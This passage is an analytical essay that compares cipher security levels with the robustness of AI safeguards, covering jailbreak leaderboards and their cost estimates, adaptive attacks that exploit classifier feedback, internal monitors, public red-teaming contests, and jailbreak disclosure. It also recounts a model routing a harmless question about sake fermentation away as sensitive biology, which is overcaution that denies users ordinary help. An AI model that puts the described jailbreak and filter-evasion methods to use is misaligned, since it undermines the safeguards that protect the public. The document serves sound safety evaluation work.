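They conclude that a filter needs about as much computing power as the model and access to the model's internals, and that government auditors should be able to inspect a model's weights. Villa and colleagues accept part of this and suggest that the "boring" component, which checks answers, may have to be about as complex as the component that writes them. But the theorems show only that certain filters fail, not that a filter with as much computing power as the model, or one with access to its internals, would succeed.

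These results also don't rule out monitoring a model's internal activity with little computing power. The detector in Fable 5.1 needs little computing power because it reads activity that the model has already used its full computing power to produce. The filters in the theorem about prompts have access only to the prompt. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) argues that outside filters miss the very rich information inside the model, and *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends internal monitors because they can be harder to bypass than filters that read only text.

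There is still little evidence that internal monitors work well. Several defences of this kind have failed against attacks designed for them. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) tested filters with different kinds of access, including access to the model's internals. Giving the filters more computing power reduced the share of harmful answers, but the share always levelled off above zero. That may reflect the particular filters Dutt tested as much as any general limit.

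NIST has also announced a proof, based on Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics, that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adaptive prompt. It therefore advises developers to keep monitoring and updating their systems. The proof establishes that a successful attack exists, but not how long it would take to find one.

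## Measuring how hard a system is to break

Cryptographers express the effort needed to break a cipher as a single number, the security level. People who test AI safeguards have tried several substitutes, including the money an attacker must spend, the hours an expert needs and the share of attempts that succeed.

### What one more bit buys

When the best attack on a cipher is to try every key, adding one bit to the key doubles the attacker's work, because each old key becomes two new ones, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1.

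DES shows what this means in money and time. Its 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 quadrillion. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. Trying every key would have taken a little over nine days. By luck, the machine found the right one after 56 hours, about a quarter of the way through.

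The same machine would have needed up to 26 years to find a 66-bit key. A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a DES key. A billion of these machines would cost $250 trillion and need about 120 billion years to try every value.

A longer key adds little work for the defender. AES scrambles each block in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key and 10 rounds with a 128-bit key, so encryption takes about 40% more work with the longer key. An attacker who tries every key has 2^128 times as many to try.

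Cryptographers measure the difficulty of an attack in operations rather than money because prices change. In 1977, Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine to break DES would cost $20 million. A slower one built in 1998 cost about $250,000, although the number of DES keys had not changed. Anyone who knows the number of operations can work out the cost at today's prices. That number changes only when someone finds an attack that needs fewer operations, as Shamir did for the knapsack cipher.

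### Why safeguards have no key length

In June 2026 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that defenders have exploited this imbalance for many years but cannot expect it elsewhere. Computer security is much more even, and a new attack or defence can shift the advantage overnight. A cipher is mathematics, which people can define and analyse precisely, but to protect anyone it has to become software that runs on a computer, connects to a network and depends on users. Each of these adds weaknesses that a longer key doesn't fix. Schneier notes that AI has become superhuman at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. He thinks it will probably learn to repair them too, and doesn't know whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

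The tolerated failure rates that Carlini quotes from David Evans show the difference. For a cipher the rate is 2^-128, so an attacker who makes a million independent attempts has about one chance in 3 × 10^32 of succeeding. For an ordinary computer system it is 2^-32, which gives the same attacker one chance in 4,300. For a machine-learning defence it is 2^-1, and two attempts give the attacker a 75% chance.

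The developer of an LLM has no setting that doubles the attacker's work with only a trivial downside. Stricter filters stop more attacks but also block more honest users. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with FAR.AI co-founder Adam Gleave, includes a small example. Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake ferments, and the system classified the question as sensitive biology and routed it to an older model.

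Adding a layer of defence is the nearest equivalent to lengthening a cryptographic key. If 1% of attacks get past each of three independent filters, only one in a million gets past all three, and a fourth filter would divide that by 100. But filters rarely fail independently. Gleave warns that low-compute monitors which read a model's internal activity can weaken a layered defence, because several layers then depend on the same signals and may fail together. Multiplying the rates also assumes that attackers can't tell which filter stopped them. If they can, and if they can combine their methods for getting past each one, they may need about 100 attempts per filter, or 300 in total, instead of a million.

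Gleave nevertheless thinks defenders now have the advantage in one important case, preventing a model from giving detailed help with a weapon, though he spent most of a decade convinced that robustness was unsolvable. An attacker needs only one wrong label to fool an image classifier, but getting detailed help with a weapon requires a model that understands the request and keeps cooperating for thousands of words without a monitor detecting it.

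This argument does lead to an imbalance like a cipher's, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful paragraph. A one-paragraph answer then gets through 95% of the time, and a 100-paragraph answer only 0.6% of the time. But a disguise that gets the first paragraph past the monitor may well work for the other 99, in which case the extra length hardly helps the defender. Gleave is also much less optimistic about dual use, since code for an attack can look very much like code for an ordinary system program.

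### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard measures robustness in dollars. According to *AI Security Leaderboard*, the team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced specialist put together.

The test used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. FAR.AI called a combination universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in at least one field. Testing every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each one on eight requests per field. Those that worked on at least half were then tested on 24 different requests, and only those that again worked on at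 least half were tested on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 chosen by the specialist | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also resisted all 1,500 combinations. Grok 4.5 was only a partial improvement on Grok 4.3. The specialist found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in nearly every other comparison.

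When FAR.AI asked each of the 360 questions ten times without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one question, and Fable 5 for none.

The $58 is the total cost of the random search on Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks it produced. Most of those jailbreaks worked in only one field, and the technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough to develop an attack that worked in every field tested.

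Finding a first jailbreak can also cost more than the average per jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated this cost separately, correcting for jailbreaks that are near-copies of one another. The estimate assumes an attacker who tries combinations in random order, tests each on eight requests, and runs the promising ones on about 100 to be reasonably sure that they are universal. In hacking, jailbreaks of Grok cost $24 each on average, but the estimated cost of a first confirmed one was $206. Across the four fields other than biology, the estimated cost of the first one ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini.

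The cost also depends heavily on the attacker's method. Someone who skipped the quick check and ran the full test on every combination would pay about $6,200 to break Gemini's safeguards against hacking, instead of $581. FAR.AI varied these assumptions widely and the ranking of the models never changed, so it is much more trustworthy than any single cost estimate.

The prices also depend on what developers charge, because FAR.AI calculated them from the cost of using each model. A developer who doubled its prices would double the cost of a jailbreak without making the model any safer. Gemini's average of $278 is nearly five times Grok's, partly because the random search found three and a half times as many jailbreaks in Grok and partly because the search cost more to run on Gemini.

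For the two models with no universal jailbreaks, FAR.AI estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than about $14,000. Taken at face value, that is about 240 times the figure for Grok, and a cipher designer could get about the same factor by adding eight bits to a key. The 40-fold rise in expert hours that AISI measured between model generations equals a little over five bits. These are large improvements for AI safeguards, and FAR.AI credits the best ones to more than a year of work on layered defences, but they are far smaller than the 72-bit difference in key length between DES and AES-128.

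### How reliable the zeros are

FAR.AI used automated graders to decide which answers were harmful enough to count as jailbreaks, and compared their decisions with human judgments on 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that weren't jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of those that were.

This miss rate matters because the bar for a universal jailbreak is 75%. If the graders' misses were spread evenly, a combination that truly worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and wouldn't count. In biology the graders missed a third of the real jailbreaks, so even a combination that always worked would be expected to score 67%. The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the graders did recognise the ten biological jailbreaks of Grok 4.3. Still, the published counts are probably too low.

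FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect the comparison between models. The argument is persuasive for Gemini and Grok, whose miss rates were similar. Nobody knows the miss rate for the strongest models, because the 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in the human check contained no real jailbreaks for the graders to miss. The graders are very unlikely to have missed hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they might have missed a few.

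These two models' results are slightly more impressive because FAR.AI first tested them with a medium amount of reasoning and the others with a high amount or more. Models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

The graders checked whether an answer was specific and relevant, but not whether it was correct. This used to be a serious gap because jailbreaking could make a model much less accurate, by up to 92% in ETH Zurich research that Gleave cites. More recent work at Anthropic found that newer frontier models lose almost no accuracy when jailbroken, so their jailbroken answers are more likely to be usable.

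FAR.AI also doesn't report how many harmless requests each model refuses. Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much of Fable 5's perfect score comes from filters that distinguish well between harmful and harmless requests, and how much comes from filters broad enough to block a harmless question about sake.

### What a run of failures can show

FAR.AI's figure of $14,000 comes from a standard calculation about tests that never succeed. Suppose a share p of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that n random combinations all fail is (1 − p)^n. If this chance is below 5%, p is too large to fit the results comfortably. The largest value that still fits is the one for which

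(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the solution is very close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failed attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of combinations work. At that rate, an attacker would need to try 333 combinations on average to find one that works. FAR.AI combined this kind of limit with the cost of testing each combination to get $14,200.

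The team writes that it is 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much. But 333 is the average number of combinations an attacker would have to try. If 0.3% of combinations work, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding one in the first 100, for less than a third of the money.

The figure may also be too high for a sensible attacker, who would do the quick check first. FAR.AI gives $14,200 with or without that check. But when nearly every combination fails, the check takes eight requests per combination, compared with 103 for the full test. By FAR.AI's formula, the minimum cost for an attacker who checks first should be about 13 times lower, or roughly $1,100. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would still cost more to break than Grok and Gemini, but by much less than a factor of a hundred.

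The rule of three applies only to attempts of the same kind as those tested. On Gemini, 1.8% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 46% of the specialist's. The random search did not show how well the specialist would do, so FAR.AI had to test that separately.

This calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If the roughly 100,000 failures in the Fable 5 bug bounty were independent, they would limit the success rate to 0.003%, or one in about 33,000. Nobody has counted how many distinct ideas were tried, but if the failures were variations on 100 ideas, the limit would be closer to 3%.

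Even if every attempt were independent, testing alone could not establish the failure rates that other fields expect. Testers would need about 13 billion failed attacks in a row to support Evans's figure of 2^-32 for ordinary computer systems, and about 10^39 to support the cipher's 2^-128. Cryptographers instead work from the known number of keys and rely on decades of study to argue that no attack is much better than guessing.

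### Success rates per attempt

When some attacks succeed, testers can report how often. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes these success rates from the company's own tests and from contests in which members of the public try to break AI models. In a contest of 24 models from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. In the company's tests of jailbreaks for chemical weapons, the rate was 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

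An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to the lowest and highest rates in the November contest and to the overall rate of 2.8% that Gray Swan reports for 5.7 million contest attempts against 26 models.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
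|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 2.8% | 25% | 94% | Almost 100% |
| 11.4% | 70% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

On these assumptions, even at a rate of 0.3%, someone who makes 1,000 attempts will almost certainly get through. An attacker reaches an even chance of breaking the best model in the contest after 231 attempts, compared with six for the worst. That difference could matter a great deal if the developer closes accounts after a few dozen suspicious messages, but very little otherwise.

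The contest's 0.3% success rate, about 2^-8, doesn't show progress from the 2^-1 that Evans gave for machine learning, because the two numbers aren't comparable. Evans was describing how often a defence fails against a strong attack, while the contest rate is an average over everything typed by thousands of people of mixed ability.

Gray Swan's totals suggest that the formula describes real attackers poorly. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about 26%, ever broke a model, and those people averaged 133 breaks each. Participants made an average of about 1,260 attempts each, and if every attempt had a 2.8% chance, practically anyone who made that many would have succeeded. Many of the people who never broke a model probably gave up after a few messages, but differences in skill must explain some of the gap. The average rate therefore makes a typical participant look more dangerous than they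 are, and a good one less.

The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. These totals count each user message as one attempt. Someone who breaks a model in every conversation, but takes 20 messages each time, has a success rate of 5% per message and 100% per conversation.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether repeating an attack helps. A 1% rate might mean that every technique works one time in a hundred, because the model's answers vary at random. An attacker who repeated any technique 100 times would then have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Or it might mean that one technique in a hundred always works and the rest never do. An attacker who picked a technique at random and repeated it 100 times would then still have only a 1% chance. The attacker would do better to switch techniques, and anyone who learned which one works would succeed on every attempt.

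### Attackers who learn

An attacker who pays attention often learns from a failed attempt. The formula for repeated attempts and the rule of three don't account for this, because both treat each attempt as independent of the ones before it.

A bicycle lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who guesses at random 40 times has about a 0.4% chance of opening it. If a flaw makes each dial click when it reaches the right digit, the thief can solve the dials one by one and is certain to open the lock within 40 tries. A tester who tried 1,000 random combinations without listening for clicks, and failed each time, would conclude by the rule of three that at most 0.3% of guesses succeed. That bound holds for random guesses but doesn't predict how likely a thief who listens for clicks is to open the lock.

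Nobody can find an AES key by getting gradually closer to it, because a key that is wrong by a single bit produces output as meaningless as any other wrong key. AI safeguards, by contrast, tend to reveal when an attempt is getting closer. Boundary point jailbreaking, AISI's automated attack, exploited this feedback in Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers for $330 in queries. That doesn't contradict the $14,000 figure for Fable 5, which has different safeguards. But the $14,000 is for a search that ignores all feedback, so an attack like AISI's could cost less.

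FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks because they require a separate search against each model, which was too resource-intensive to repeat across so many combinations and requests. It presents its test as a minimum standard that any model should meet, and acknowledges that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The leaderboard's method is therefore least informative about the two models that did best on it. Fixed attacks can greatly overstate robustness. In re-tests by Nasr and colleagues, two defences that had stopped every fixed attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro failed against most adaptive attacks.

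Defenders also learn. A developer who notices an attack in progress can retrain a filter or close the account, so an attacker's hundredth attempt may be less likely to work than the first. Gleave doubts that closing accounts achieves much at present, because resellers sell replacements cheaply. Anthropic blocks users in China, yet Gleave reports that everyone he knows there has a Claude account. He suggests requiring a minimum deposit for each account, which would make attacks more expensive in proportion to the number of accounts they use up. That would help, but much less than lengthening a cipher's key, where each extra bit doubles the attacker's work.

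Counting expert hours avoids part of the problem, because testers adapt as they go and the total includes the time they spend learning. Models still differ widely on this measure. Gleave estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break the best-defended models from OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight model and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

But an hour of expert work is a much less stable unit than an operation on a computer. Anyone could have repeated the 1998 search for a DES key and predicted how long it would take. Two machines would have finished that search in half the time, but nobody can say whether two specialists find a jailbreak twice as fast as one. A team that has broken a system already knows the answer when it repeats the test, and a new team brings different skills. Once somebody publishes the technique, the next attacker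 may need only minutes.

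## Open designs and public competitions

An AI developer can make its safeguards last longer by keeping successful attacks secret, and may want to hide the design of the safeguards too. By contrast, cryptographers mostly publish their designs, invite everyone to attack them, publish the attacks that succeed, and discard the designs that fail.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Kerckhoffs's 1883 article complaining about weak military ciphers also listed six requirements for a good one. Three concern convenience. A cipher should work over the telegraph, be portable and operable by one person, and be easy to use. Gantmann and Akhawe note that, according to Kerckhoffs, everyone accepted these three but not the others. The others were that a cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically; that it should not have to be kept secret, so that it would not matter if the enemy captured it;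 and that the correspondents should be able to remember the key without notes and change it whenever they want.

Cryptographers now call the requirement about capture Kerckhoffs's principle, and the requirement about keys explains why it makes sense. An officer who suspects that the enemy has the key can choose another the same day. But if an army relies on keeping its cipher machine's design secret, one captured machine compromises all of them, and the army has to design, build and distribute a new model. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, draws a more general rule from this. Any secret may leak, so a system should have as few secrets as possible, and they should be easy to replace.

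A government can follow the principle and still keep a cipher secret, as long as the cipher is strong enough to survive publication. The US government seems to have managed this with SKIPJACK, a cipher with an 80-bit key that it announced in 1993 as part of a scheme to let its agents decrypt messages with a court order. Smid (2021) recounts in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that the government tried to reassure critics by having five experts examine the secret design, including Ernest Brickell, who had broken a more elaborate version of the knapsack cipher. They found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds about the scheme.

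SKIPJACK was probably a strong cipher for its key length, and cryptographers considered it one when the government published it in 1998. By then the key escrow scheme that used it was already failing. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, had found a flaw in the part that gave government agents access, and American companies doubted that foreigners would buy products with such a feature. Smid wonders whether a larger group of designers would have avoided the flaw.

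### The AES competition

Smid was responsible for the next attempt, at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the successor to the agency that had adopted DES. NIST needed a replacement because DES's 56-bit key had become too short. After SKIPJACK, it doubted that people would accept another cipher that the government had designed and evaluated itself, so it asked the world's cryptographers to submit designs and attack one another's. NIST had no money to pay them, but the winners would have the honour of seeing their cipher become the standard, and the attackers would get material for papers and dissertations. Smid recalls that it was far from clear whether this would be enough.

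NIST settled the rules for the AES competition before anyone entered. In January 1997 it published draft requirements for comment, and in April it held a workshop where participants recommended key lengths of 128 and 256 bits. This spared NIST another argument like the one over the DES key. The formal call in September asked for a cipher with 128-bit blocks and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. Designers had to supply a full specification, source code and their own analysis of known attacks. According to *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), security mattered most. It ranked ahead of cost, a criterion that included speed and memory use, and ahead of qualities such as flexibility and simplicity.

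NIST received 21 submissions by the deadline in June 1998, of which 15 were complete. They came from 12 countries, and their designers included IBM, Deutsche Telekom and university researchers. About 200 cryptographers attended the first conference that August, where audience members proposed attacks on the spot. Some of the designers were also leading codebreakers. Eli Biham, who had helped develop differential cryptanalysis, worked on a cipher called Serpent, and David Wagner, who later helped break A5/1, worked on Twofish. As competitors, they had a strong reason to look for flaws in rival entries.

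A year of public analysis produced major attacks on five candidates: DEAL, FROG, HPC, LOKI97 and MAGENTA. NIST also dropped five candidates without major attacks, and explained why in its *Status Report on the First Round*. CAST-256, for example, had no known weakness, but Serpent offered similar security and suited small devices better. In August 1999 NIST announced five finalists: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish.

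The experts largely agreed with these decisions. At the second conference, in March 1999, NIST had polled the audience on which ciphers should go through. Rijndael got 77 votes in favour and one against, while LOKI97 got one in favour and 86 against. NIST later chose the five most popular ciphers, and the five least popular were the five with major attacks.

During the first round of the AES competition, designers could not change their ciphers. Before the second, they could propose small changes, but NIST warned that substantial ones would invalidate most of the existing analysis. HPC's designer submitted a version meant to fix its main weakness, but NIST still dropped the cipher. Retraining an AI classifier after a successful attack can likewise invalidate earlier test results, but no one requires the developer to restart the evaluation.

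During the contest, cryptographers also discussed how to compare ciphers that nobody had broken. One way is to attack versions with fewer rounds and see how many rounds the attacks can break. A cipher with 32 rounds whose best attack breaks nine has a larger security margin than a cipher with ten rounds whose best attack breaks seven.

The second round lasted until May 2000 and drew 136 sets of public comments. NIST then had to choose among five ciphers that all seemed secure. Nechvatal and colleagues considered giving each a numerical score, but they made an overall judgement instead because many of the criteria were too subjective and people would dispute the weights. Serpent had a larger security margin than Rijndael but was slow, whereas Rijndael had a good margin and was fast on almost everything. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard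 on 26 November 2001. Even in this unusually successful contest, NIST could use the attacks to rule out unacceptable ciphers but still had to judge how much weight to give speed.

Before the competition, NIST worried that the National Security Agency might find a weakness in a candidate cipher and classify it, which could force NIST to reject the cipher without saying why. NIST discussed this with the agency but never found a good answer, and the situation never arose. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 based on an evaluation it did not publish.

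### Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

In 2016 NIST began a similar competition for public-key systems that could withstand quantum computers. Two of the most serious failures among the candidates came late. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow in about 53 hours on a laptop. Rainbow was one of three finalists for digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the owner of a particular key. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, an encryption system, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had moved SIKE into a fourth round weeks earlier.

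SIKE had been in the competition since 2017, and the attack relied on a theorem that a pure mathematician had published in 1997. Years of failed attacks had therefore shown only that cryptographers had not noticed the connection. The competition still worked as intended, because NIST had not standardized SIKE or Rainbow. Researchers also learned which parts of the designs to keep. In 2026, UOV, the simpler system on which Rainbow was based, was still a candidate in a later NIST competition, and Beullens was on the design teams of three of the remaining entries.

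That contest, for additional signature systems, attracted 50 submissions by its June 2023 deadline, according to PKI Consortium's *Update on the NIST standardization of additional signature schemes* (2025). NIST accepted 40, cut them to 14 in October 2024 and kept nine in May 2026. One of the nine, HAWK, was fast and had short signatures. NIST openly asked for attacks throughout. Liu's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2* (December 2025) encouraged people to look for errors in the candidates' specifications and proofs. When NIST advanced HAWK, it asked for more work on the assumption behind the scheme.

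Like the Merkle–Hellman knapsack, HAWK disguises something easy. Its designers took a very regular lattice and transformed it so that outsiders would struggle to recognise it. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and HAWK co-designer Ludo Pulles showed that an attacker who knew a certain kind of extra symmetry in the lattice could find the secret much more easily, by searching a lattice with roughly half as many dimensions. They had no such symmetry, so HAWK remained safe.

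Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a cryptographic weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage. Several copies of the model worked together, and one rejected the crucial idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised on project management.

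The attack lowered the estimated work of recovering a key as follows, according to The Hacker News (2026):

| Version of HAWK | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (a small version meant as a target) | 2^64 | 2^38 |
| HAWK-512 | 2^150 | 2^108 |
| HAWK-1024 | 2^288 | 2^182 |

Anthropic described this as cutting HAWK's key strength in half. The hardest step did shrink by about half, but the security level in bits fell by between 28% and 41%. Nobody can carry out the attack on the two larger versions. Even 2^108 operations is about 270 million times the 2^80 that Carlini thinks a determined nation could perform. But HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the system on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published. Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its security but made it too inefficient to compete.

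Léo Ducas, one of the designers, denied that HAWK was completely broken. "We went one step too far", he told Leiden University (*AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). The two sides could disagree about the word "broken" and still agree on what to do, because they accepted the same estimates and HAWK no longer offered the security its designers had promised.

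Outsiders could also check the result. Anthropic released a program that recovers a HAWK-256 key in an average of three hours and 42 minutes on a large server, then signs a message that NIST's software accepts. Mythos Preview's other main result was much harder to check. It sped up an attack on seven of AES-128's ten rounds by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs about 2^105 chosen messages, so nobody can run it in full. Two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the result was correct.

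Claimed attacks can be wrong too. In June 2026 four researchers published a possibly far more devastating attack on HAWK, but said they had not tested its assumptions, one of which turned out to be false. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes using AI models to build the attack in two days. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 tries on the smallest test size and in none of 51 tries when Saarinen doubled the size. So few tries prove little, but a number closely tied to the expected amount of guessing grew about 360-fold, whereas the four researchers' claim implied that the guessing would grow only about eightfold.

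A model found an attack on HAWK in 60 hours, after two years of expert review had missed it. According to Ducas, three or four earlier attacks had come very close, van Gent thought only one modest step was missing, and a person reached similar results later the same week. The model benefited from those published near misses, so its success does not show that the review was worth less than the model's 60 hours. The case still weakens any argument that a design must be sound because people have studied it for years. If attackers suddenly get much better, earlier failures to break a design become weaker evidence that it is sound.

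### Contests to break AI systems

These competitions were informative because everyone attacked the same published designs under rules agreed in advance, successful attackers earned recognition, the work went on for years, and NIST dropped the designs that were broken. A few academic AI contests have copied much of this by choosing attack goals whose success is easy to recognise.

In 2018 Tom Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest for classifiers that only had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any picture, not just slightly altered ones, as long as it unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle. A classifier could decline to answer when it was unsure, but one confident mistake counted as a break. The rules avoided Evans's problem of knowing the right label by excluding pictures whose label people might dispute.

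In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on machine-learning security, teams built defences to stop a language model from revealing a secret string, then attacked one another's defences. They broke every defence at least once, and the organisers published more than 137,000 of their conversations with the models. In LLMail-Inject, a later contest that Microsoft helped run, 839 participants tried to hijack an email assistant by sending it messages. The organisers published their 208,095 different submissions. An attack succeeded if the assistant took an action its user had not authorised, so a program could determine who had won.

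Gray Swan's Arena is much larger and tests leading commercial models. Since September 2024, Gray Swan has held 19 challenges on 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its biggest contest so far, on prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes. In the first contest, two years earlier, people broke some open-source models within minutes and could usually break the best-defended models within about a day.

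The Arena lacks almost every feature that made the AES competition informative. Gray Swan hides the models' names during a contest. This may stop participants from favouring or avoiding a particular company, but it also prevents them from studying a system beforehand, as Kerckhoffs would have assumed an enemy could. Bounty participants usually know which model they are attacking but not how its filters work. Developers can change those filters as soon as a bounty ends, so later researchers may be unable to repeat the test.

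Researchers can keep attacking a published cipher long after its release. In 2023 and 2024 a research institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash prizes for breaking practice versions of McEliece, an old public-key system. Two years after the contest closed, Saarinen broke five versions that no one had solved in time, one of them in just over six minutes on a laptop. Anyone can check the recovered keys with the contest's own software. The method works only on certain parameters, which researchers now know are unsafe, and doesn't break the standard version of McEliece. It is hard to imagine anyone going back to attack Fable 5 as it was in June 2026.

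AI contests are also short. Gray Swan's November 2026 contest lasted 12 days, whereas AES candidates faced 21 months of public attack, and even that would not have been long enough to expose the flaw in SIKE. The prizes are also small compared with the cost of a serious attempt. The Arena has paid about 12 cents for each of its 8.5 million conversations, and Anthropic's earlier $25,000 prize for a universal jailbreak would have covered only a quarter of the computing bill for the HAWK attack. OpenAI offers far more for ordinary software flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company increased those rewards in November 2026 and pays extra for good reports, including ones that reliably demonstrate the flaw.

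Skilled, willing attackers may be scarcer than money. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are able and willing to attack the latest systems, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Academic codebreakers build their careers on published attacks, and a confidential bounty offers no similar career benefit.

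Finally, AI contests rarely eliminate any models. Participants occasionally broke even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November contest, so if Gray Swan had followed NIST's example and discarded every broken candidate, none would have been left. It publishes a ranking instead, which helps customers choose between models but doesn't establish that any of them is good enough. NIST could be strict because it had 15 candidates, needed only one and could keep using older ciphers in the meantime.

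### What secrecy can protect

There is a good argument that AI safeguards need more secrecy than ciphers do. Nobody was using HAWK to protect anything when Anthropic published the attack on it, but a working jailbreak for a commercial model is immediately useful to criminals, and people are already looking for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models.

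Kerckhoffs's reasoning also allows some secrecy. He wanted the secret part of a system to be easy to replace, and developers can replace a classifier faster than an army could replace its cipher machines. Anthropic trained a new classifier within 18 days in June 2026. A secret classifier is therefore somewhat like a key. Secrecy can also make a defence harder to attack, at least for a while, as it did for MELON.

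However, the comparison with a key is weak in two ways. First, a new key is unrelated to the old one, so someone who stole the old key has to start again, whereas a retrained classifier probably shares many of its predecessor's blind spots because it is trained on much of the same data. Second, an attacker can learn a great deal about a classifier by using it, as AISI's boundary point attack showed, so hiding the design keeps out casual attackers much better than determined ones.

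Secrecy also makes a robustness claim hard to check. To judge a claim that a safeguard survived a bounty, people need to know who took part, what they tried, what the rules were and how many attempts partly succeeded. Usually only the developer knows all this, and it has a commercial interest in the claim. The developer may be telling the truth and still fail to convince anyone, as SKIPJACK shows. Confidential bounties also prevent outsiders from building on each other's partial attacks. Van Gent and Pulles published a partial attack that did no harm to HAWK, and it became the starting point for the successful one. When a bounty participant gets halfway to a universal jailbreak and can't tell anyone, the next outsider has to repeat the same work.

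Some secrecy improves a test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, but it still publishes the results. With a confidential bounty, by contrast, the developer decides what the public learns about its product.

### The dispute over jailbreak reports

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper, a manager at the research programme MATS, and Gleave complained that researchers who find a dangerous jailbreak often have no safe way to report it. They wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any specific route for such reports. Both companies ran bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers had to apply to join. Participants signed a non-disclosure agreement and could not see the criteria that the companies used to grade their reports. Anthropic's terms prohibited participants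 from discussing jailbreaks without its agreement, even those it had already fixed.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offered less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others, but it still found that companies disputed the severity of its findings and set their own timetable for fixing them.

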